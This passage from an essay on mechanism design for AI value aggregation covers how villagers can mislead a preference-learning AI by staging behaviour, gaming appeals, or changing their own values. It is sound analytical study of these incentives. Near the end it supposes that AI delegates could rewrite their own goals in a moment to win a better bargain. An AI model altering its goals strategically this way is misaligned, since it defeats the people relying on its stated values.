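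### Staged evidence

If the AI learns from behaviour, people can mislead it by acting differently while it watches, as Fickinger and colleagues showed. How much they gain depends on what the other people value. In a simulation from an earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues had a robot learn from two people moving around a grid, whose squares had three features a person might value. The second person valued two of them. If the first person valued one of those two, the second did best by behaving naturally. If the first valued only the third feature, the second did better by taking a misleading route while the robot was watching.

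The incentive also depends on how long the AI's choice will last. Fickinger and colleagues note that people give less weight to the direct results of their own behaviour when the robot will act more times afterwards. Ana therefore has more reason to mislead the AI about a dam that will stand for decades than about a decision that lasts one season.

The AI could rely only on what people did before the decision came up, when they would have had little reason to stage their behavior. But that evidence may be out of date. If a dry summer has lowered Ana's true score for the wells to 0.5, the dam now has the higher total, 2.0 to 1.9. An AI that relies on last year's evidence would still give the wells 2.1 and choose them. And if the AI regularly makes decisions for the valley, people always have a later decision to stage their behavior for.

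### Appeals

Ben would presumably want to correct an AI that put his score for the wells at 0.8. But his correction would be a report, and Ana could submit one too. If the AI accepts any correction within 0.2 because its estimates may be off by that much, Ana can lower her 0.7 to 0.5, and her original lie works again.

Appeals also correct errors selectively, because people will object when the AI misjudges them to their disadvantage but stay quiet when the error favours them. So even if everyone who appeals is honest, the remaining errors will tend to favour those who said nothing. The AI could demand evidence, but people would choose which evidence to show.

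Refusing all appeals would keep the process free of reports, but it would harm anyone the AI misunderstands, who is most likely to be someone like Ben. It would also be hard to defend to him, because the group would be overruling him about his own values.

A better compromise might be to let the AI choose two finalists without asking anyone, then hold a majority vote between them. The vote is strategyproof as long as people can't influence which finalists the AI chooses. It protects the majority from the AI's mistakes about which finalist they prefer, but it ignores how strongly anyone feels, so the dam would be built in the valley.

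### Changing what you want

Even if the AI could read everyone's values perfectly and accepted no appeals, people might still change their values to get a better result. The contributor who raised this in 2010 observed that the person's present self would have got what they wanted, even though their future self might be unhappy with the outcome.

If Ana could bring herself to value the wells at only 0.5, the AI would read her correctly and choose the dam. By her original values, she would gain 0.3, exactly as she did by lying. The definition of misreporting doesn't cover this, because her new score is true. But the mathematics is the same. If V_i is her original set of scores and W_i the set she could adopt, she gains whenever

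V_i(f(W_i, V_−i)) > V_i(f(V_i, V_−i)).

This is the condition under which she would gain by falsely reporting W_i. So the theorem still applies to an AI that reads minds, if people can choose what it will find in them. Conversely, a strategyproof rule gives people no reason to change their values, at least as judged by the values they start with.

Most people can't do this at will. Ana might manage it by spending a year among people who hate wells, but she could go too far or change in ways she didn't intend. And if the wells won anyway, she would enjoy them less than she would have otherwise. An AI delegate might be able to rewrite its own goals in a moment, so the problem is probably more serious for groups of AIs than for villages.

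In another online discussion of how AIs might bargain, one participant proposed treating an agent that has changed its goals as if it still had the original ones, and an agent that someone else built as if it had its builder's goals. Another participant imagined AIs that could read each other's entire histories, including those of any earlier versions. The first participant expected that existing bargaining theory would then be enough, if the agents tried to bargain well.

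For people, this remedy would also penalise honest changes. Someone who now cares about clean water because they had a child would have to accept a decision based on their old values. The AI could make exceptions for changes that weren't strategic, but it would then have to judge people's motives. If people knew in advance which date's values would count, they could change theirs before that date.
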